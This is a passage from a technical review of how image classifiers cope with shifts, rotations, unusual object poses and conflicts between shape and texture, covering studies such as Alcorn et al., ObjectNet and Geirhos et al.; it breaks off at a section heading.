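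Azulay and Weiss explain why blurring is only a partial solution. Between convolutions, a CNN applies nonlinear operations, such as setting all values below a threshold to zero. Suppose that blurring and subsampling have turned a signal into 0 4 4 0, and a shifted copy of it into 1 6 1 0. Both add up to 8, so the shift has not changed the total. If the next operation sets everything below 5 to zero, the first signal becomes 0 0 0 0 and the second becomes 0 6 0 0, so the totals now differ. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

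A network that never subsamples avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 and found it perfectly invariant to shifts, with about the same accuracy (80%) as a similar network with subsampling. On large images, this takes far more computation. Zhang estimates that computing every position would multiply the computation by 4 in the second group of layers of a typical CNN and by 256 in the last.

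### What random cropping teaches

Because of subsampling, the architecture does not guarantee invariance, but the network might still learn it from randomly cropped training pictures. Azulay and Weiss argue that it does so only for pictures like those in the training set. Training rewards the network only for labelling the training photographs correctly wherever the crop falls, and these photographs are rather alike because of photographer's bias.

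They tested this by scoring how closely each validation photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using ResNet-50's internal features. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. All the images were ordinary crops, so black borders cannot explain the result. However, unusual photographs are also harder to classify, and small shifts more easily change predictions that are less confident, so the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

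The networks with blurring showed the same dependence, with up to 20% changed labels for atypical photographs.

### Rotations and shifts together

Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst combination of rotation and shift on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, shifting the smaller CIFAR-10 images by up to 3 pixels. They chose their limits to keep the images visually similar, but did not measure human accuracy.

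They compared this exhaustive method, called grid search, with gradient search, the usual method in work on adversarial robustness. Gradient search starts from a random angle and shift, computes which small adjustment would most increase the network's error, makes that adjustment, and repeats this 200 times.

Gradient search lowered accuracy only to 62.7% on CIFAR-10 and 63.1% on ImageNet, about the same as a single random rotation and shift (60.9% and 63.4%). Trying ten random combinations lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy much further, to 20.1%. Plots of the error against angle and shift have many small peaks, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on the nearest one. Anyone who tested a classifier with gradient search alone would therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

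Rotation did more harm than shifting. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was 45.0% for rotations alone and 60.4% for shifts alone.

Rotating a picture also pushes its corners out of the frame. To check whether this missing content caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with a wide black margin, so that nothing was lost. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4%.

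### Augmentation, robust training and voting

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training pictures too. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with two further methods.

| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, standard training | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| Random rotations and shifts in training | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| Worst-of-ten training | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
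| Worst-of-ten training, with voting | 93.4 | not given | 77.3 |
| **ImageNet**, standard training | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts in training | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-ten training | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-ten training, with voting | 74.9 | not given | 56.5 |

On ImageNet, random augmentation raised average accuracy by 5 points and worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 10. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy rose by more points than average accuracy because it started near zero, but it was still 32 points below the average. After augmentation, average accuracy was as high as accuracy on unchanged pictures.

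The gap arises because random augmentation minimises the average penalty for poor answers across pictures and their shifts and turns, while worst-case accuracy counts a picture as a failure if any combination causes a mistake. If a network mislabels a picture at 8 of the 775 combinations, a random draw will hit one of them about 1% of the time. Those mistakes add little to the average penalty, so training does little to correct them.

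Robust training minimises the largest penalty L that any permitted change to a picture can produce, averaged over pictures. Finding that largest value exactly would require a grid search for every picture at every step, so Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random changes and trained on the one with the highest L. This made training about six times slower. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points over standard training without lowering accuracy on unchanged pictures, a much better result than random augmentation achieved.

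Voting takes place after training. The network labels several copies of the picture, each with a random shift of up to 5% and a random rotation of up to 15 degrees, and the most common label becomes its final answer. This works when the network labels most versions of a picture correctly. Voting raised the standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%, but it lowered the worst-case accuracy of the standard network for handwritten digits from 26.0% to 18.8%.

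The benefit of augmentation also depended on details that would seem hardly relevant to a person. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotated pictures with black corners. Its worst-case accuracy was 59.9% when the test pictures also had black corners, but 40.6% when mirrored parts of the picture filled the corners. Azulay and Weiss also found that augmentation on CIFAR-10 helped mainly within the range of sizes and shifts used in training.

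### Shifts in transformers and other later models

A vision transformer might be expected to handle small shifts worse than a CNN. It divides the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this step is mathematically a convolution that moves a whole patch at a time, so the network subsamples heavily from the start. Standard vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position, so they represent the same patch differently in different places.

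Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual labels change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reports only minor losses in accuracy for shifts of up to 16 pixels, with transformers about as robust as CNNs, but these averages don't show how many individual labels changed.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) counted how often shifting an image changed the label a model gave it. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully visible after every shift. Their models included OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images.

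| Photographs that keep their label (%) | One random one-pixel shift | Every one-pixel shift | Every shift up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 97.9 | 94.4 | 85.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.2 |
| Alias-free CNN | 99.1 | 97.3 | 87.7 |

The problem has shrunk since ResNet-50 but has not disappeared. More data does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50, while ConvNeXt-Large, a CNN trained only on ImageNet, is slightly more stable than DINOv2.

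Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change how OpenCLIP and DINOv2 internally represent about 40% of pictures. This is the share of photographs for which at least one of the shifts changes the nearest neighbour among some 1,300 others of the same class, not the share whose label changes. This test is very strict because two photographs of golf balls may be almost equally close to a third.

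The alias-free CNN is part of a line of work that tries to build invariance into the architecture. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a network that achieves this without blurring, by choosing which values to keep based on the picture's content. In the pooling example, the network would compare 0 1 0 1 with 1 1 1 1 and keep the set with the larger values, whichever position that set starts from. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023), Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues adapted the idea to four types of transformer and reached 100% consistency.

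These guarantees hold for cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. When a camera moves, new content enters instead. The guarantees may also fail for shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Michaeli and Soudry found that a small transformer with content-dependent subsampling kept its label in 100% of cases after whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but in 94.0% after half-pixel ones. The corresponding figures for their own design, which blurs throughout and changes how patches exchange information, were 99.5% and 99.4%. Its accuracy was 81.8%, against 82.0% for the unmodified transformer, and it needs more computation.

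Shifman and Weiss make classifiers more robust to small shifts without retraining them. A fixed formula scores every 140-by-140-pixel region of the image, and the classifier receives only the region with the highest score. The formula has to select the same region again after a shift, but that region doesn't have to contain the object. With DINOv2, 98.8% of photographs kept their label under every one-pixel shift, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The protection weakens as shifts grow, because a higher-scoring region is more likely to enter the frame.

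The position of the patches still matters for tasks that label every pixel. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with the patch grid in four positions and averaged the results. On the ADE20K scene dataset, averaging raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.8% to 45.2% for DINOv2 and from 48.8% to 49.6% for DINOv3. In a separate test on street scenes, the four runs took about four times as long as one.

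### Turned pictures in later models

Large models are also still sensitive to in-plane rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features that four image encoders compute for a picture and for its rotated copy. The encoders include DINOv2 and the one inside Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model. For all four, the features became less similar as the angle grew, and DINOv2's changed most steeply. This does not necessarily lead to a wrong label, and a model can only report how far a picture has been turned if the features differ.

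*What DINO saw* (2026) measures the effect on labeling each part of a picture. The labels from a simple classifier using DINOv2's features had an overlap of 0.76 with the true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.46 after a quarter turn, with the features turned back before scoring, but stayed at 0.76 after a cyclic shift. Position codes do not seem to be the main cause, since a version of DINOv2 without them fell to 0.44. A more likely cause is that the training pictures were mostly upright, which would also affect recognition when an object turns in three dimensions.

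## Familiar objects in unusual poses, 2018–2019

Web photographs rarely show objects from unusual angles, so two research groups produced such images themselves to test out-of-plane rotation. Alcorn and colleagues rendered them from three-dimensional models. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in randomly chosen positions.

### Rendering a bus from any side

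A three-dimensional model describes an object's surface as thousands of small triangles, with images of its paint and other details wrapped around them. A renderer is a program that computes how the model would look to a camera. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, and the other ten were things that might appear near a road, such as a traffic light, a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd.

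Six numbers determine the object's pose. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, and distance from the camera), and three give its rotation. Yaw turns a standing bus as if on a turntable, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

In the main experiment, a program chose all six numbers at random. The angles could fall anywhere in the full circle, the distance varied over a wide range, and the object's centre had to lie inside the frame. The renderer drew the object against a plain grey background, and Inception-v3, a CNN with 77.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, labelled the picture. Alcorn and colleagues tried a million poses per object in each of three lighting conditions, which made 90 million pictures.

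For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly. This is the source of the widely quoted figure that the network misclassifies 97% of poses. The results varied a lot between objects:

| Object | Random poses labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Jeep | 0.3 |
| Minibus | 0.8 |
| School bus | 3.5 |
| Fire engine | 4.3 |
| German shepherd | 9.6 |
| Traffic light | 15.0 |
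| Street sign | 26.3 |
| Umbrella | 49.9 |

Lighting made little difference. For the median object, accuracy in the best and worst lighting differed by 2.3 percentage points.

The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Inception-v3 was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a typical probability of 0.21 for its top label, against 0.41 when it was right. Ignoring low-confidence answers would therefore avoid many of these mistakes, but not all. The network labelled the school bus in one pose "punching bag" and a motor scooter "parachute", both with probabilities that round to 1.0. Errors with a probability of at least 0.7 were spread almost evenly across the range of poses, while correct answers clustered around certain angles and short distances.

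### How small a turn is enough

To measure sensitivity to small changes, Alcorn and colleagues chose 100 random poses for each object, all of which Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They then tried 100 random values for one of the six numbers defining each pose, keeping the other five fixed. The table gives medians across objects.

| Number changed | Changes that caused an error (%) | Smallest change found to cause an error |
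|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42 | 2.0 pixels |
| Up or down | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69 | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83 | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81 | 9.2° |

From a typical starting pose, some change in pitch of about eight degrees was enough to cause an error, though this does not mean that most turns of that size do. The starting poses were random ones that the network got right, and many were probably close to poses that it got wrong. The network may tolerate larger turns from a canonical pose, such as a bus standing on its wheels.

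Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. They targeted each object's 50 most common wrong labels, looking for the pose whose rendered picture maximised the probability that the classifier gave to the target label. The most successful method changed each number describing the pose slightly in both directions, measured the effect on that probability, and moved the pose in whichever direction raised it. This method reached the target in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

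Gradient search had done much worse when Engstrom and colleagues applied it to two-dimensional rotations and shifts. Here each search began from the best of 300 random poses, which probably kept it from getting stuck at a poor local optimum.

### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, then tested other networks on the same images. For the median object, AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the images and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%.

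These numbers are less informative than they look, because AlexNet mislabelled 99.7% of even randomly chosen poses. Agreement on the wrong label is better evidence of a shared weakness. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 for 27.7% of the pictures, and AlexNet did so for 10.1%, far too often to be coincidence with 1,000 possible labels. All three networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

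The test of YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO, used 13 objects that the detector recognised well in ordinary views. As a baseline, YOLOv3 correctly labelled 81.0% of pictures showing random poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got right. It correctly labelled only 24.5% of pictures showing poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong. YOLOv3 therefore also failed on 75.5% of these pictures, although it differed from Inception-v3 in design, training pictures and task.

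COCO has only 80 classes, with a single label for all trucks, so YOLOv3 did not have to distinguish a moving van from a trailer truck. It still recognised 1.1% of the difficult poses of the moving van and 0.3% of those of the school bus. Confusion between similar ImageNet classes therefore cannot explain most of the errors on these two objects.

### Training on rendered poses

Alcorn and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training an AlexNet on ImageNet plus 39,000 rendered images of difficult poses that a classifier had confidently mislabelled, 1,300 for each of the 30 objects. They tested it on new random poses of the same objects and on seven other objects from the same classes that they had not used in training.

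| Random poses mislabelled, median object (%) | Ordinary AlexNet | Trained on rendered poses |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in training | 99.7 | 6.7 |
| Seven other objects of the same classes | 99.8 | 89.2 |

The network learned to recognise 30 particular objects from almost any side, but it learned little about the classes they belong to. Its confident errors on the seven other objects fell from 48.2% to 33.3%.

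The experiment was not a very fair test of the idea. Each class had only one rendered object, so nothing in training showed the network which features different school buses share. The rendered pictures also had 30 new labels instead of the existing ImageNet labels. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the network could have used the grey background to separate the rendered pictures from the photographs, and then only had to tell 30 objects apart. They suspected that many more 3D models per class would help, but high-quality models were expensive and no suitable public collection existed.

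Another option is to train on pictures taken from the viewpoint of cars and trucks instead of pictures that people composed to look good. Kunz (2019) suggests this in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, an article for Adobe Research, which took part in the study.

### What the 97% covers

The 97% figure is the median over 30 objects, and the average is about 93%. The figure depends on which poses the program drew, so it is not an error rate that a driver might encounter.

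Most of the poses were ones that vehicles take only in accidents, if at all. A hypothetical network that always recognised a bus when its pitch and roll were both within 30 degrees of upright, and never otherwise, would be right for 2 poses in 36, or about 6%, even though it recognised nearly every bus on the road. Each angle falls within 30 degrees of zero one time in six, so both do in one pose in 36. Another one in 36 has both angles near 180 degrees, which also puts the wheels at the bottom.

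The distance range also matters because an object's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. A program that samples distances evenly therefore produces many pictures of small objects. Fatima and colleagues found that shrinking an object to a sixteenth of the frame cut ResNet-50's accuracy by about half, even without rotation. An object close to the camera can extend beyond the frame.

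But small size and artificial rendering do not always cause failure. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same search on three footballs, which look much alike from every side, and Inception-v3 mislabelled only 4 to 5% of the pictures. The error rate was nearly 50% for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, though many of the errors were near misses such as "golf ball". The footballs' distinctive pattern may have made them easier to recognise, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation. Still, size and rendering alone do not easily explain the 97% error rate for the school bus.

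Unlike later studies of unusual poses, this one did not measure human accuracy on the random poses. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the pictures, and their examples support this. Some of the others, such as a distant jeep seen from directly below, must be very hard for anyone to recognise.

### Checks against photographs

Alcorn and colleagues rendered objects in ordinary views, turning each one through 12 yaw angles at three distances, and Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the renders correctly. This is higher than its accuracy on ImageNet photographs, but they had kept only objects that the network recognised with high confidence.

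They also compared renderings with photographs directly, using 17 further objects. They found photographs of each real object, removed the object with editing software, and put a rendering in the same pose in its place. The network's top label was the same for the photograph and the rendering in 71% of 56 pairs. So the renderings are decent substitutes for photographs, but swapping one for the other can easily change an individual label.

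To check whether the failures also occur outside the renderer, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 web photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their 30 objects in the same poses. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the network mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings. This is weak confirmation, because the network mislabels about the same share of renderings in random poses. Where the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the network labelled about 45% of the renderings correctly, so the rendered objects may have been somewhat easier to recognise than real ones.

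In the simplest check, the experimenters filmed a real phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from unusual angles. Inception-v3 recognised all four in canonical poses but confidently mislabelled some of the other frames. These frames and the web photographs show that real objects cause such errors, but not how often, because in both cases the experimenters selected pictures that the network had got wrong.

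Alcorn and colleagues took a sample of difficult poses and used AlexNet's internal features to look for the most similar pictures among the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class. None showed the object in a similar pose, which fits the explanation that photographer's bias left such views out of the training set.

### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues avoided the uncertainties of rendering by using real photographs. Workers recruited online took the pictures at home with their phones. An app described an object in words and asked whether the worker had one. It almost never showed an example, because that might have led workers to look for a typical specimen. It then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. To explain the rotation, the app showed a box with labelled faces turning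 from the object's usual position into the required one. The box stayed on the screen over the camera picture so that workers could line up the object with it, which they did to within about 20 degrees.

Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, which show 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. The checkers did not reject pictures for being hard to recognise. Everything in the collection is a household item that a person can safely pick up and turn, so there are no beds, plants or buses.

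ObjectNet is a test set, and its licence forbids training on it. ImageNet includes 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes, and Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks on these, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, for example, labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. Newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap did not close.

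In a preliminary test, seven people were about 95% accurate. They had to say which objects were present in the scene, which is easier than guessing the one object the label refers to.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the unusual rooms, rotations and camera angles. Their evidence is weaker than it appears because they used ResNet-152's accuracy to pick the best and worst of the four rooms separately for each class, and then averaged across classes. The averages for the best and worst rooms differed by 15 points. The same procedure gave a difference of 20 points for rotations and 15 for camera angles.

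Ranking the rooms by accuracy produces a gap between the best and the worst even if the room has no effect, because one room will always come out best by luck. Each class has only about 40 pictures per room, so with an accuracy of around 29%, luck alone would separate the best room from the worst by more than 10 points. The overall drop in accuracy does not depend on this ranking, but the paper's estimates of each factor's contribution do. ObjectNet is therefore poor evidence of how much pose affects accuracy.

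Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, to test whether the networks only needed to get used to this style of photograph. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. This suggests that ObjectNet's difficulty goes beyond camera quality or lighting. But the network could not learn new visual features because only its last layer was retrained, so full retraining might have helped more.

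### Cropping and labels

Like ImageNet, ObjectNet gives each picture a single label, but its pictures more often contain several objects. A photograph labelled "mug" may also show a kettle and a toaster. Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the original test mixed up two tasks, finding the object and recognising it. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, and gave six networks only the contents of the box.

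Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points compared with his own results for the whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. His results for whole pictures were lower than those Barbu and colleagues originally published, possibly because the images were prepared differently. Compared with their scores, the gain was only 10 to 15 points. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of networks trained on larger datasets, used the same boxes in a later version and also found a clear improvement.

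Borji estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best original scores, a generous assumption, scores on ObjectNet would be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. He concluded that ObjectNet was still a hard and useful test.

Cropping removes competing objects, enlarges the labelled object and shows the network where that object is, which people in the preliminary test had to work out for themselves. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) suggests that cropping helps for reasons besides reducing the mismatch with ImageNet's close-ups. Borji adapted one copy of ResNet-18 to whole COCO pictures and another to cropped ones, then tested each on the kind of picture it had trained on. The first was 66.9% accurate and the second 78%. The test had only 300 pictures from ten classes, so the exact difference is uncertain.

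Some of ObjectNet's labels are also doubtful. Borji found mislabelled images, including a "pillow", a "skirt" and a "tray", and groups of classes that people can easily confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. One pet food container was recognisable only from the writing on it. He did not count these cases, so his work doesn't show how much of the drop they explain. They probably don't explain most of it if people score near 95%, though that figure comes from a different task.

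### ObjectNet and newer models

Developers now use ObjectNet mostly to test networks that learn to match web pictures with captions. Such a network can classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class and choosing the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its model beat all other networks of this type on an average over ImageNet and five related collections, including ObjectNet. The other collections include sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because earlier networks got them wrong. A higher average can therefore come from better recognition of sketches, without improvement on unusual poses.

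*IronViT* (2026) omits ObjectNet. In its zero-shot comparison on ImageNet and four variants, the model from *Perception Encoder* and a similar model, SigLIP 2, have the highest averages. This comparison does not directly test recognition from unusual angles.

A high score on ObjectNet would not be clear evidence of progress on pose, because backgrounds and camera angles vary along with rotation, and the collection has a centre bias. Models trained on web pictures may also have been trained on the test photographs. Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every photograph to help anyone with access to a training collection find copies in it. Testers must remove the border before using the photographs.

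## Shape against texture, 2018–2019

When an object turns, its outline in the image changes much more than the pattern on its surface, so the effect on a network depends on which of the two it uses. Three papers from 2018 and 2019 challenged most researchers' assumption that CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape.

### The earlier belief

The usual account is that a CNN's first layers detect edges, later layers combine these into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this the shape hypothesis and quote versions of it from well-known 2015 reviews.

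It also matched what psychologists knew about people. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a type of experiment that Barbara Landau and colleagues ran in 1988. The experimenter shows someone an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name, and asks which other objects have the same name. People tend to choose objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size.

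Ritter and colleagues tested Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, by comparing its internal features for an object with those for two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour. The features were closer to those of the shape match in 68% of cases with photographs from a psychology laboratory, and in 97% with pictures from the web. This shows a bias towards shape over colour, but the experiment did not test shape against texture.

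Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named 80 to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Removing the colour lowered their accuracy by about 15 points, and filling the object with black lowered it by about 30 more. People also found the silhouettes harder, though they still did better than the networks. Kubilius and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned abstract representations of shape from photographs alone.

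A network that correctly names 40% of silhouettes is almost certainly using some kind of shape information. But a silhouette contains both short pieces of outline, such as the curve of a handle, and their overall arrangement, and this experiment could not separate their effects.

### Silhouettes, glass animals and jagged edges

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate shape from texture in five experiments, mostly with VGG-19. The first used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. The next three used photographs of glass figurines, outline drawings, and plain black silhouettes. In pilot tests, people readily named the objects by shape.

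| VGG-19, scored by shape | Pictures | Top answer correct | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes with another object's surface | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 |

In the first experiment, VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in 5 of the 40 pictures, the texture in 4 and neither in the other 31, including an aeroplane with an otter's fur that it labelled a "hatchet". When Baker and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two relevant labels, texture was ahead in 23 pictures and shape in 17. Shape was ahead for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The experiment is sometimes cited as showing that texture outweighs shape, including in a later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, but the original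 result was less clear.

Surface colour affected VGG-19's classifications even when it carried no information about the object. The network placed the correct label in its top five for 20 black silhouettes, but for only 9 when the same silhouettes were red and 7 when they were white on black. For a red cannon, its top five included "fire engine".

The fifth experiment tested the distinction between local and overall shape directly. Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and made two versions of each. One had its parts rearranged, which kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall form. The other kept the overall form but had a sawtooth edge along its contour.

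| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct label in top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, one-second view | 28% | 92% |

Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks use local features of contours but have no access to an object's global shape. They doubted that different training could change this, but did not rule it out.

The contrast with people is striking, but six pictures are a small sample, and Baker and colleagues chose ones that VGG-19 already recognised. The sawtooth edge probably added misleading cues as well as removing local ones, since VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles.

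### Classifying from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that can use only local features and tested how well it classifies images.

Brendel and Bethge built a network called a BagNet by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each final feature depends on a single small square patch of the image. The network scores every patch separately for each of the 1,000 classes, averages each class's scores over all patches, and picks the class with the highest average. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so the network cannot use their arrangement. They write that five separate wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

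| Patch width (pixels) | Share of the image's area | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 70.0 |
| 17 | 0.6% | 80.5 |
| 33 | 2.2% | 87.6 |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9 |

(The figures for 9 pixels and for ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues. They give slightly lower values than Brendel and Bethge for the other two patch sizes, 80.3% and 86.4%.)

A BagNet using patches 17 pixels wide is about as accurate as AlexNet. The patches that contributed most to each class show how this is possible. Anglers like to hold up the tench, a large fish, for the camera, so the BagNets often identified the class by fingers in front of a greenish background. They recognised flamingos by their beaks and confused them with storks.

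BagNets show that much of ImageNet can be solved without global shape. Ordinary networks might still solve it differently, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities in how the two behave.

In one test they covered several separate squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a class's score add up exactly to the joint effect if the squares are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks such as ResNet-152, which combine more information from distant parts of the image.

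Brendel and Bethge used a program to scramble photographs in a way that kept their local features but lost the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled pictures are hard for a person to recognise. However, the program preserves statistics of VGG-16's own internal features, which favours that network. Brendel and Bethge add that the method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons not fully understood.

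They concluded that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part". This conclusion seems fair for VGG-16 but weaker for the deeper networks.

### How to give a cat an elephant's skin

Neither study had tested a network on natural-looking pictures in which a clear shape conflicted with a clear texture. Geirhos and colleagues did this with style transfer, a technique best known for making photographs look like paintings.

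*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) introduced the method. It takes a content image, such as a photograph of a cat, and a style image, such as a close-up of elephant skin. A CNN trained to recognise objects processes both images, and the program records how strongly each filter responds at each position.

The content of the cat photograph is the full record of responses in one of the network's layers, including their positions. The style of the elephant skin is a summary that leaves the positions out. For filters i and j in a layer, the program multiplies their responses at each position k and adds up the products:

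G(i, j) = sum over k of F(i, k) × F(j, k).

The table of these sums for all pairs of filters is called the Gram matrix. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes each entry as a measure of how often two features appear together.

Suppose one filter responds to wrinkles and another to grey. In a small image with four positions, the wrinkle filter's responses are 2, 0, 1, 0 and the grey filter's are 1, 0, 3, 0. The Gram matrix entry for this pair is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the patches of the image are rearranged, the responses might become 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0, 3, 0, 1, but the entry is still 5. If grey and wrinkles never occur in the same place, the entry is 0. The matrix therefore records that the grey areas are wrinkled, but not where they are.

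The program then starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce

L = α × (difference in content from the cat) + β × (difference in style from the elephant skin),

where α and β set the balance between the two. The result has the contours of a cat and the surface of an elephant. For one such picture, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. It had labelled the original photograph "tabby cat".

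### 1,280 pictures in 16 categories

Geirhos and colleagues used the same 16 categories as in their earlier noise experiments. These were five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). For each category, they collected ten pictures of objects on a white background and three pictures of textures. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture was a picture full of bottles, which contains plenty of local shape.

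The experiment used only objects and textures that all four networks tested (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) classified correctly, so a network's failure to answer "cat" could not be due to an inability to recognise the original photograph.

The 160 objects and 48 textures could form 7,680 pairs, too many for one session. Geirhos and colleagues made five pictures for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict.

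Ten people took part in the main experiment, which followed the procedure of the noise experiments. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds according to the paper's detailed timings, though its main text gives 300. Participants were told that they should choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. Before the experiment, they practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake.

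Five simpler experiments checked what people and networks could do with each kind of information alone:

- the original objects in colour
- the same objects in greyscale
- black silhouettes of the objects
- line drawings made by a program that detects edges
- the texture pictures.

People and networks recognised nearly all the colour, greyscale and texture pictures. The way the colour and texture pictures were selected guaranteed this result for the networks. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even larger for edges. Geirhos and colleagues did not treat this as decisive, because line drawings look very unlike the photographs the networks had trained on. The pictures with conflicting cues were meant to avoid this problem by looking more natural.

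### Counting the answers

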